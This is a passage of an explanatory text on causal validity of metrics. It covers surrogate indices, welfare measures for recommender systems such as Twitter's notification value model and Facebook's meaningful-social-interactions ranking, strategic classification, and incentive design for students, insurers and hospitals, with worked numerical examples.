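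The study shows that two weeks of a metric can predict two months of the same metric. It does not test whether the metric reflects what viewers value. The first 14 days also make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) followed newspaper subscribers for longer. After the first month, an index gave estimates of a treatment's effect indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to treat by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice.

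Many firms use the term "surrogate index" more loosely than Athey and colleagues do. In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on industry practice, participants used it for almost any formula that turned short-run effects into a long-run estimate, including the short-run effect on a metric multiplied by a fixed number. Chou and colleagues report that by early 2025 Netflix had computed its newer metric, whose weights come from the effects of past experiments, for 257 tests.

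### From drugs to people

A drug's effects don't depend on which marker researchers measure. Flecainide acts on the heart in the same way whether a trial counts extra beats or deaths, so past trials of similar drugs are useful evidence about the next one. Drug companies know which markers regulators accept and can choose which compounds to develop with that in mind, but they can't change how a compound acts once the trial begins.

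A teacher whose bonus depends on a test score can respond by teaching to the test. This breaks surrogacy, which requires the bonus to affect learning only in ways that the score captures. Comparability is also doubtful, because teachers had less reason to inflate the scores in older records. Prentice's warning that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments therefore applies to rewards as well. If a school has shown that a test predicts later reading when teachers have no bonus at stake, it has validated the test only for those conditions. To find out whether the test still predicts later reading under the bonus, the school would have to introduce the bonus for some classes and then measure the pupils' reading in another way.

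## How is the outcome itself measured?

Such a school also needs another measure of reading, such as a second test, a teacher's judgement or a questionnaire, and any of these can go wrong too. All the causal methods described so far need some data on the outcome. An analyst who has only the reading app's records of minutes cannot learn whether reading improves comprehension, even if the app carefully randomises its reminders. Even the surrogate index relies on older records that include the long-term outcome.

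Suppose the app asks parents how well their child understands what they read, and stores the answer as the outcome. It also sends parents a weekly report of minutes, and parents who see a high number give a higher rating. The rating is then

Y = W + 0.3M

| Action that adds one unit of minutes | Effect on comprehension, W | Effect on parents' rating, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Better books | 1.0 | 1.3 |
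| Pages that keep turning after the child has left | 0 | 0.3 |

A randomised trial of the reminders would find an effect of 0.5, which is correct for the rating but not for comprehension. A larger trial would only make the 0.5 more precise, and a trial of the self-turning pages would show a benefit that doesn't exist. The bias arises because the action changes the rating by a route other than comprehension. If parents were merely careless, so that the rating was comprehension plus a random error, the trial would still find 0.2 on average, with more noise.

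Subscription services often use retention as their outcome. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, suggests that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but it models only what people choose. If some subscribers stay because they find it hard to stop watching, even a perfect estimate of the effect on retention could mislead about their welfare.

### What makes a measure valid?

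*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test results, so correlation between the two is not enough. In the app's causal graph, comprehension has no effect on minutes, so minutes are not a valid measure of comprehension.

A valid measure of the outcome is therefore a downstream metric. Manheim cites this definition to support his warning about rewarding metrics that do not cause the goal, but that warning concerns causation in the opposite direction, from the metric to the goal.

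This definition of validity is easy to meet, because it requires a measure to respond to the outcome but allows it to respond to other things too. The parents' rating meets it because comprehension affects the rating. A quiz with leaked questions also meets it, as long as understanding still makes some difference to the score.

The condition that the attribute exists is harder to meet for welfare. Health, friendship, enjoyment and a sense of purpose may be parts of one attribute, or they may be separate things that share a name. If they are separate, no single score measures welfare.

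Most educational testers instead hold that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores. On that view, a reading test can be valid for comparing classes but stop being valid once a teacher's bonus depends on it. By the causal definition, the test still measures reading, though probably less well.

### Four kinds of welfare data

A common survey question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" According to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a post from a non-profit whose members include technology companies, passing moods have little effect on the answers, and the answers fit the way people make major decisions. But one product is a small part of most people's lives, so its effect on their answers is likely to be small. An experiment needs about 39,000 respondents in each group to have an 80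 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.02 standard deviations. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* points out that people also tire of surveys and that some kinds of people answer more often than others. If a change drove away the unhappiest users, average satisfaction among the rest would rise even though nobody's life had improved. Paying a fixed panel of users to answer the survey would help with this.

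Retrospective judgements are more specific. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, suggest showing users a summary of what they saw over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matched their goals. Many people, when they look back, say they watch more television than they endorse. However, users can judge only the month they experienced, not the one a different algorithm would have produced.

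Another approach is to ask people what they would ideally choose. This accounts for differences between people better than an expert's list of good content does. But it takes no effort to say you would like to read more about foreign policy, and some answers will reflect how people want to be seen.

Economists traditionally infer welfare from choices, on the assumption that people choose what is best for them. Platforms have enormous amounts of data on choices, which commit people's time or money in a way that stated preferences don't. The main objection is that people can be tempted by things that don't serve their long-term interests. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a model by Anwar and Hardt in which a recommender exploits such temptation by steering users towards things they engage with but find unsatisfying. In that case, more data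 on choices makes the recommender better at tempting people.

### Value as a hidden variable

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) looked for a way to use behavioural data without assuming that people value whatever they engage with. They studied notifications that Twitter selected with machine learning, such as a message that several accounts had liked a tweet. In their model, the user either values a notification (V = 1) or does not (V = 0). Nobody observes V, but it affects whether the user clicks, replies, retweets and so on. The recommender should maximise the probability that V = 1, given everything the user did.

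Records of behaviour alone can't identify this probability, because they don't show which behaviours go with value. Milli and colleagues therefore chose an anchor, a signal whose relation to value they assumed they knew. The anchor was a click on "See less often" for a notification, and they assumed that users never do this to one they value.

Some invented numbers show how the anchor helps. Suppose users value half of all notifications. They favourite 10 per cent of all notifications, but only 2 per cent of those they mark "See less often". If the marked ones are typical of unvalued notifications, users favourite 2 per cent of all unvalued notifications. Let x be the share of valued ones that they favourite:

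0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × x = 0.10, so x = 0.18

probability of value, given a favourite = 0.5 × 0.18 / 0.10 = 0.9

The same method breaks down for clicks. Suppose users click 20 per cent of all notifications, but 50 per cent of those they mark "See less often", because they often look at a tweet before rejecting it:

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × x = 0.20, so x = −0.10

A probability can't be negative, so the calculation must contain an error. The error was to treat notifications marked "See less often" as typical of those users don't value, when clicking a notification makes a user more likely to press that button. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem on Twitter and solved it by adding arrows to the graph from clicking and opening a notification to "See less often".

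With those arrows, the model needs another source of information about how often users click things they don't value. Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with ones that an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users click 14 per cent of the random notifications and 20 per cent of the chosen ones, then:

0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × x = 0.20, so x = 0.26

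probability of value, given a click = 0.5 × 0.26 / 0.20 = 0.65

For later behaviours, such as favourites, the model repeats the anchor calculation separately for notifications that users clicked, opened or left alone.

Milli and colleagues fitted three versions of the model to three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given one behaviour. Without any information, this probability would be 0.5.

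| Behaviour | Behaviours independent, given value | No arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often" | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stay for over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The zeros are negative values that Milli and colleagues rounded up. Only the full model gives the pattern they expected, in which each of these behaviours is evidence of value and a retweet is stronger evidence than a click. In that model, a long session was good evidence of value (0.91) when the user had come to Twitter by opening the notification, but weaker evidence (0.64) when the user was already in the app.

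This is encouraging but doesn't show that the model measures value. Milli and colleagues added the arrows after simpler versions gave implausible results, so we would expect the final results to look plausible. They recommend comparing the measure with users' survey answers, and watching whether more users complain or leave once a recommender optimises it. They don't report doing either check.

The anchor assumption may also be wrong, because someone might press "See less often" on notifications that they value but receive too often. *Beyond Engagement* adds that it isn't obvious what the button does, and that people who run recommenders find that only 1 or 2 per cent of users adjust any control. The definition of "value" for all users therefore depends on how a small minority uses one button.

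The estimates also depend on the assumption that users value none of the random notifications. If they valued a fifth of them, the estimate for clicks in the invented example would rise from 0.65 to 0.75. Milli and colleagues also acknowledge a more awkward problem, which arises if the old algorithm was already optimising for clicks. Its notifications would then get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value, and the model would count successful clickbait as evidence that people value what they click.

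### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users scroll through, would favour "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that interacting with people we care about can be good for well-being, while passively reading or watching may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Facebook therefore had an outcome (well-being), a metric (meaningful social interactions) and a causal argument that increasing the second would improve the first.

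Facebook took the causal argument from earlier research on active and passive use. It surveyed thousands of people about which content they found most meaningful and used their answers to design the system. The answers informed the metric, but they did not show whether increasing the number of meaningful interactions would improve anyone's well-being. Partnership on AI calls the lack of a public evaluation the biggest weakness of the work. In 2021, Stray and colleagues noted that Facebook had still published no information about the outcome.

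*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on internal documents, describes a points system in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Before those multipliers, ten long comments in a furious argument were worth as much as 300 likes. The research had been about contact with people one cares about, so it offered little support for much of what earned points.

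Tests in August 2018 showed that people were spending less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The fall in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Publishers and political parties complained that the new ranking rewarded outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent.

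Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that people were likely to reshare or comment on further down a chain of shares. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it materially lowered the interactions metric. The company was weighing possible harm to users against a metric it had introduced partly for their benefit.

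Facebook had mixed motives for the update from the start. The documents show that the company was worried about falling engagement, and *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) describes the update's purpose as reversing that fall.

This evidence doesn't show the effect on well-being either. The Polish figure is one team's estimate, and a Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) studied posts from pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. It found that the update greatly increased the political share of this content, mainly by making non-political posts less visible. The data cover what users could have seen from those sources, not how the change affected users' lives.

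### Recommending what people wish they wanted

An experiment can at least compare different measures of welfare directly. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both answers from people's reactions to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received one recommendation, chosen according to their predicted actual preferences, according to their predicted ideal preferences, or at random.

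The main analysis covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of preference led to different articles. All of them had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Result | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
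| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Targeting actual preferences led to more clicks and enjoyment, while targeting ideal preferences left people feeling better off. Random assignment makes both comparisons trustworthy, so a designer still has to decide which measure is closer to welfare. Reports of feeling better off also deserve some caution, because someone who says they would ideally read an article on personal finance will probably say that reading it made them better off, whether or not their finances improve. The experiment covered a single article, and people who can leave a website may not keep reading what they ideally want to read.

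### Changing real feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer and measured more outcomes. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants got either the ordinary feed or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of those also demoted toxic posts. The other three added reliable news, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

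Averaged over the five alternatives, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

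The hostility result was significant at the 5 per cent level, but the study had ten main outcomes, so one such result could easily be chance. A 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that demoted polarising posts on X for ten days had found a similar reduction of 2.1 points, but Stray and colleagues report that a 2026 study of switching X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds found no effect on hostility between parties. The null result for well-being is also uncertain, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

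In another field experiment, a large short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that the campaign instead led to a lasting increase in both late-night and overall use. The proposed explanation is that the campaign temporarily changed what people saw, and their reactions gave the recommender new information that made it more engaging. The study measured use, so it doesn't show how the campaign affected anyone's sleep or well-being.

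### Who chooses the outcome?

In the six-month experiment, adding news reduced hostility between parties by 0.044 standard deviations and worsened users' experience of the platforms by 0.068. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but it couldn't determine whether the change was worth making. That depends on how much political hostility matters compared with users' experience of the platforms, and on whether people who never use them but live with the political consequences should also count.

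*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a harder case. Suppose a user asks for dieting videos, the platform can infer that the user probably has an eating disorder, and research shows that dieting videos harm such people. A causal model can predict the harm, but it can't determine whether the platform should override the request. Better data on welfare wouldn't settle this either, because the answer depends partly on how much weight to give the user's autonomy.

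One answer is that the people affected should choose the metric. Partnership on AI argues that anyone who optimises for a group's well-being owes that group a say in what is done on its behalf. Facebook's users answered surveys about meaningful content but had no part in choosing the metric. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer food-delivery service that went further. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and the models voted on how to allocate deliveries. The designers reported that the new system distributed food better and that people considered it fairer.

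This is much harder for a platform with billions of users, and Partnership on AI admits it isn't clear how to ask them. Manheim recommends structured discussion and compromise when goals conflict, but warns that this takes too much effort for many small decisions.

Participation also involves a value judgement about which voting rule to use. The food service used a Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Option A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so B wins, although a majority put A first. Whoever chooses the Borda count over a simple majority has decided that broad acceptability matters more than being most people's first choice.

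## How can a scoring rule reward improvement and not gaming?

Even when everyone agrees on the outcome and can measure it, the measurement often comes too late. A bank has to decide on a loan before it knows whether the customer will repay, so it scores applicants on what it can see now. Applicants who know what the bank looks for will change those things whenever the loan is worth more to them than the money and effort the change takes.

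Computer scientists call the study of this situation strategic classification. Its early models assumed that changing one's features (the recorded facts that a rule uses) never changes the true outcome. Every response to a rule therefore counted as gaming, and the designer's job was to make the rule hard to influence. But someone who finds a better-paid job to get a loan also becomes more likely to repay it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use causal models to distinguish gaming from improvement.

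### Improvement as a causal effect

Their framework combines a model of how people respond with a model of what their responses do. A person with features x, facing a rule f, chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where c is the cost of the change to that person. This choice is called a best response. The causal model then treats the change as an intervention that leaves the person's unobserved circumstances as they were.

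Suppose a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and add to, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing teaches people to program, the rule produces better engineers, but if skilled people just tend to contribute more, applicants will contribute more without becoming more skilled. The company's past records could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

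Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule brings about as

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before

I(f) is the average effect of exposure to the rule on the outcome, with exposure treated like a medical treatment. If I(f) is positive, the rule incentivises improvement, and otherwise it incentivises gaming. Prizes for minutes in the reading app would give I(f) = 0.2 if every child responded by reading one unit more, and I(f) = 0 if every child let the pages turn by themselves. Since I(f) is an average, it can be positive even if the outcome gets worse for some people. It also leaves out the resources people use to respond.

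### Costs matter as well as causes

A rule can reward improvement without using any feature that causes the outcome, as an exam with new questions does. Miller and colleagues give a formal example of this. It can be read as a hiring case in which X is an applicant's practice, Y is their programming skill and Z is their score on a coding test.

X = U₁

Y = X + U₂

Z = Y + U₃

The U terms are independent noise. The employer looks only at the score, which is downstream of skill, so f(z) = z.

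An applicant can change practice by p and the score by s, where s is the total change in the score. The cost is ½aᵀCa, where a = (p, s) and the cost matrix is C = [[1.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]]. Written out, the applicant maximises

s − ½(1.25p² − ps + s²)

The best choice makes both derivatives zero:

1.25p − 0.5s = 0

−0.5p + s = 1

The solution is p = 0.5 and s = 1.25. Skill rises by as much as practice does, so I(f) = 0.5, even though the employer never looks at practice. This happens because the −0.5 in the matrix means that practising makes the score easier to raise.

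If both off-diagonal terms are +0.5 instead, the solution is p = −0.5 and s = 1.25, which gives I(f) = −0.5. The score goes up by the same amount, but applicants practise less and become worse programmers. This could happen if memorising old test questions took up the evenings they used to spend practising. The causal graph and the rule are identical in the two cases, so an employer who knew only the graph could not tell which one to expect.

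### Why designing incentives takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues also consider a procedure that takes data and a cost function, and either returns a rule with positive I(f) or correctly reports that none exists. They prove that someone who already knew which variables in a causal graph were directly linked could use this procedure to find the direction of every arrow.

The proof takes one link at a time. For the link between contributions and skill, it goes as follows.

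1. Make skill the outcome, and invent a cost function that lets people change their contributions for free but makes any other change too expensive to be worthwhile.

2. Ask the procedure for a rule that improves skill.

3. If contributions cause skill, some change in contributions raises average skill, and a rule can reward exactly that change. The procedure must therefore return a rule. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions can't affect skill, and the procedure must report failure.

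Either answer reveals the direction of the causal arrow. Observational records cannot generally reveal it, so a procedure that always succeeds must use causal information from another source.

The theorem assumes that, for every arrow, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average. This assumption holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails if, for example, Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and has mean zero, because changing X then changes the spread of Y but not its average.

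The theorem does not show that good incentives are impossible to design. Miller and colleagues write that their results are "not hardness results per se", since they add no barrier beyond the usual difficulty of learning causes from observational data. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for every cost function, whereas an employer with one rule to assess can test it on some applicants.

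### Making study the best use of an hour

Teachers can sometimes get the effort they want even when every measure is easy to game. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) consider a student who divides a fixed amount of time between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers. The table uses their numbers for the effect of an hour of each activity and assumes, for simplicity, that each additional hour of an activity adds as much as the first.

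| An hour spent on | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the student's test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5 because it raises just one of the marks. Studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

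This stops working if cheating and copying become too effective. If each adds 5 points an hour, a student can replace an hour of study with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, get the same marks, and use the remaining 0.2 hours to raise them further. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can then make the student study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If students can't make it, some weighted sum of the marks will induce the effort the teacher wants, so a more complicated grading formula never succeeds where every weighted sum fails. Diminishing returns to effort change which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

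Adding a second measure that the desired effort also raises can help, even if the new measure is no harder to game than the first. A review site, for example, might rank restaurants by both their ratings and their number of visitors. A restaurant can buy fake reviews to raise its ratings or pay people to check in to raise its visitor count, but better food raises both.

This requires the teacher to know the causal effect of each activity on each mark, and the student to understand the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who may not fully understand the rule or the causal graph. For example, a student who underestimates how much studying helps may cheat even when the weights are right.

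### Safer drivers, accurate prices or true causes

A car insurer might want a pricing rule to make drivers safer, match prices to each driver's risk, and correctly estimate what makes driving safe. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses an invented example to show that one rule may not do all three.

The insurer can see whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively the customer drives. Only defensive driving and the licence reduce accident costs, by one unit each. The licence helps because motorcyclists understand how other motorcyclists will react. Customers can respond to the rule by buying a new car or learning to ride a motorcycle. A new car adds two units of defensive driving because people want to protect it. Learning to ride earns the licence but removes two units of defensive driving because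 it turns people into thrill-seekers. Minivan drivers are often careful parents, but buying a minivan doesn't make anyone more careful.

| Feature that the insurer rewards | Effect on safety of rewarding it | Helps to predict risk? | Does the feature itself make driving safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | +2 | No | No |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | Yes | No |
| Motorcycle licence | 1 − 2 = −1 | No | Yes |

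Rewarding the licence makes the roads more dangerous. The licence makes its holder safer when everything else stays equal, but nobody can get it without changing something else. If the insurer could observe defensive driving and reward it too, customers would gain 2 from buying the car and lose 1 from learning to ride, so they would have the right incentives.

An insurer that cares mainly about safety can find a good rule without knowing these effects. Shavit and colleagues suggest that it first publish a rule with no rewards, then a separate rule rewarding each visible feature alone, using new customers each time. The insurer then compares average accident costs under each later rule with those under the first. In the example, the gains are 2, 0 and −1. The best linear rule of a given overall strength weights the features in proportion to these gains, so it rewards car ownership and penalises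 the motorcycle licence at half the rate.

This gets around the obstacle in Miller and colleagues' theorem, because each published rule is an experiment. The insurer can run all the rules at once on separate groups of customers. But prices will be less accurate in the meantime, and the insurer must wait for accidents to happen. Shavit and colleagues think such methods work better for outcomes that arrive fairly soon, such as short-term loan repayments, than for long-term ones such as professional success. Their analysis also assumes linear effects and new people in every round.

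### Changing the rule as an instrument

A published rule can also help estimate which features cause the outcome. Suppose a university gives more weight to school grades for a random half of its applicants. These applicants study harder, so their school grades rise by 0.2 points on average, and their college grades are later 0.1 points higher. If the rule change affected college grades only through school grades, each extra point in school grades raises college grades by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 points. The rule change is an instrument, like the reminders in the reading app.

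*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) develops this method for several features at once. If the university varies its rules enough and chooses them independently of applicants' backgrounds, two-stage least squares recovers the effect of each feature.

Harris and colleagues tested the instrumental method on simulated applicants based on records of 1,000 real students. Some simulated applicants came from disadvantaged backgrounds, which lowered their school grades, their scores on the SAT (an American admissions test) and their college grades. The researchers set the true effect of the SAT score on college grades to zero. Ordinary regression still estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 points, and this error did not shrink as more applicants arrived. The instrumental estimate moved towards zero over 5,000 applicants.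 The simulation tests the statistical method and doesn't show whether the real SAT measures anything that matters at college.

Varying the rules means holding similar applicants to different standards, which may seem unfair. The university can keep the differences small, but then it learns slowly. Halving the typical variation in the weights quadruples Harris and colleagues' error bound, and the university then needs 16 times as many applicants to bring the bound back down. Another problem is that a real university sees college grades only for the students it admits, while in the model it sees an outcome for every applicant.

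The method also fails if people can change hidden causes of the outcome. In the insurance example, rewarding car ownership adds one unit of ownership and two units of safety, so the instrumental estimate would be 2. But all the added safety comes from more defensive driving, and ownership itself has no effect. As with the reminder that contained a useful tip, the estimate correctly measures the effect of the rule, not of the feature.

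Harris and colleagues see fairness as another reason to want the true effects. Two applicants might have equal school grades and equal ability to improve them, but only one can afford a course that raises SAT scores. If the SAT has no effect on college grades, a rule that rewards it favours the richer applicant for no good reason. They prove that using the true causal weights prevents such gaps, and that other weights can make the gaps arbitrarily large. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (2025) notes that classifiers that are fair by traditional standards may not be fair once people adapt to them.

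### The price in accuracy

A rule that uses only causes discards information. In a small invented example, the outcome is Y = X + U, where the bank can see X but not U. The bank can also see R = U + e, which has no effect on the outcome but is correlated with U. X, U and e are independent, each with variance 1.

A prediction from X alone misses U completely, so its error has a variance of 1. Adding ½R to the prediction cuts this to 0.5. Now suppose that applicants inflate R by different amounts, unrelated to anything else. The bank can subtract the average inflation, but if the inflation has variance G, the variance of the error becomes

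0.5 + 0.25G

The rule with R remains more accurate than the causal rule until G exceeds 2, so gaming has to vary a great deal between people before the bank would predict better by ignoring R. A bank that retrained its rule could also reduce the weight on R instead of dropping it.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) analyses how adaptation affects each kind of feature. When people inflate a non-causal feature, its values no longer mean what they did, because people can now have a high R without a high U. Raising a causal feature also changes the outcome. If the hidden causes are unrelated to the observed ones, each value of the causal feature still implies the same chance of a good outcome, and only the number of people at each value changes. But many people may move to values that were rare in the old data, where the rule has little evidence to draw on.

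Horowitz and Rosenfeld therefore use all the features and train a classifier to anticipate both how people will respond and how the outcome will change. They tested it on card-fraud and spam data, with ten rounds of retraining.

| Method | Accuracy on card fraud | Accuracy on spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary retraining in every round | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Anticipating responses but assuming that outcomes stay fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% |
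| Anticipating both responses and outcomes | 87.8% | 92.7% |

A classifier that used only causal features also improved over the rounds, but much less than the full method. However, Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated both the responses and the new outcomes, and they gave the full method correct information in advance about which features were causal. When they gave it incorrect information instead, its accuracy fell gradually.

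The spam test also shows how a scoring rule can do harm when its designer assumes that outcomes are fixed. The method that made this assumption turned 7.2 per cent of cases from good to bad, because it encouraged people to raise a feature that helped in moderation but hurt in excess. Its designer would have estimated its accuracy at 91.2 per cent.

People can also spend more on improving than they gain from it. On card fraud, the best method raised the share of good outcomes by 12.2 percentage points, but users' average benefit, after subtracting what they spent on changing their features, was −0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.25 under ordinary training. Under the definition of I(f), this rule would still count as a clear success.

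More recent work finds conditions under which a scoring rule can use only causes without losing accuracy. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, study cases where hidden circumstances matter only within a limited range. Suppose a borrower repays if income plus hidden circumstances is at least 10, and hidden circumstances are worth between −2 and 2. Everyone with an income of 12 or more repays, nobody below 8 does, and people in between may or may not repay.

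A bank that requires an income of 12 will at first reject some people who would have repaid. But if everybody between 8 and 12 is able and willing to raise their income to 12, they all qualify and repay. Those who can't reach 12 started below 8 and would not have repaid, so the bank makes no mistakes. This holds even if some applicants who start below 8 also raise their income to 12, since anyone who reaches 12 repays. If the bank also gave credit for something that doesn't affect repayment, applicants could put their effort into that and then default.

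The result depends heavily on people being able to raise their incomes enough, which many borrowers cannot do. Góis and colleagues also consider cases without such a limited range. In those cases, error comes partly from bias after the population changes and partly from ignoring some features. A causal rule does better only when it reduces the error from bias by more than the error that ignoring features adds. They argue that borrowers can gain in the long run from a bank that anticipates their responses, because gaming may later harm the borrower too. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

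### Paying hospitals for the difference they make

Organisations can raise a score by choosing whom they serve, without changing anyone's features. After New York published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals had a reason to operate on healthier patients, and a 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues found that severely ill patients did much worse. In *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023) argue that a regulator should reward hospitals for how much better their patients do than they would have done without treatment.

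An invented hospital with 100 patients of each type shows why the exact form of the reward matters.

| Patients | Survival without surgery | Survival with surgery | Effect of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 97% | 95% | −2 points |
| Moderately ill | 80% | 86% | +6 points |
| Severely ill | 30% | 60% | +30 points |

If the regulator rewards the average survival of treated patients, the hospital operates only on the mildly ill, scores 95 per cent and causes two deaths. If the regulator rewards the average effect among treated patients, the hospital operates only on the severely ill, because the moderately ill would lower its average, and saves 30 lives. If the regulator rewards the total effect, the hospital operates on both the moderately and severely ill, the two groups that benefit, and saves 36 lives, the most possible.

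The regulator calculates the total effect by adding up each treated patient's outcome minus an estimate of what that outcome would have been without treatment. Wang and colleagues show that this reward leads the hospital to choose the best set of patients to treat if the estimates are right on average for each type of patient and the hospital knows no more about its patients than the regulator does. The regulator could base the estimates on clinical trials or on records of untreated patients elsewhere.

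The total effect is a poor way to rank hospitals, because a large hospital will beat a small one that treats each patient just as well. Hospitals whose patients are easier to help will also rank higher. Wang and colleagues correct for this by reweighting each hospital's results to match a common reference population. As long as every weight is positive, a hospital still gains from treating exactly those patients who benefit. But somebody has to choose the reference population, and that choice gives some patients more influence on the ranking than others.

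Hospitals usually know more than the regulator, which brings back the incentive to select patients. Suppose half of the moderately ill patients are robust and half are frail, and only the hospital can tell them apart.

| Moderately ill patients | Survival without surgery | Survival with surgery | True effect | Effect that the regulator credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 95% | 94% | −1 point | 94 − 80 = +14 points |
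| Frail | 65% | 78% | +13 points | 78 − 80 = −2 points |

The regulator's estimate of 80 per cent without surgery is correct on average for this group. Yet the hospital earns credit for operating on robust patients, who do slightly worse with surgery, and loses credit for operating on frail patients, who do better with it. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss per patient, compared with the best choice of treatments, is at most twice the average gap between the regulator's estimate and the better estimate the hospital could make. Here the gap is 15 points, so the loss can be at most 30 points, and it is actually 7.

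Giving the regulator more information can make outcomes worse. Wang and colleagues fitted a model to data on 7,264 stroke patients and treated its predictions as the true outcomes. The best choice of patients for an additional drug gained 0.025 per patient on an outcome scale from −4 to 3. When the regulator knew nothing about individual patients, rewarding the total effect led to a loss of 0.049, worse than giving the drug to nobody. When the regulator adjusted for age and sex, the loss grew to 0.064. Adjusting for more of the important characteristics eventually reduced the harm, and fewer than half of the 20 available were enough to achieve most of the gain.

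The hospital can also influence the comparison if the regulator bases its estimates on the hospital's own untreated patients, because the hospital decides whom to leave untreated. Keeping patients who would have done well without surgery out of that group lowers the estimate and makes every operation the hospital performs appear to achieve more.

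## Why can a causally validated metric still be gamed?

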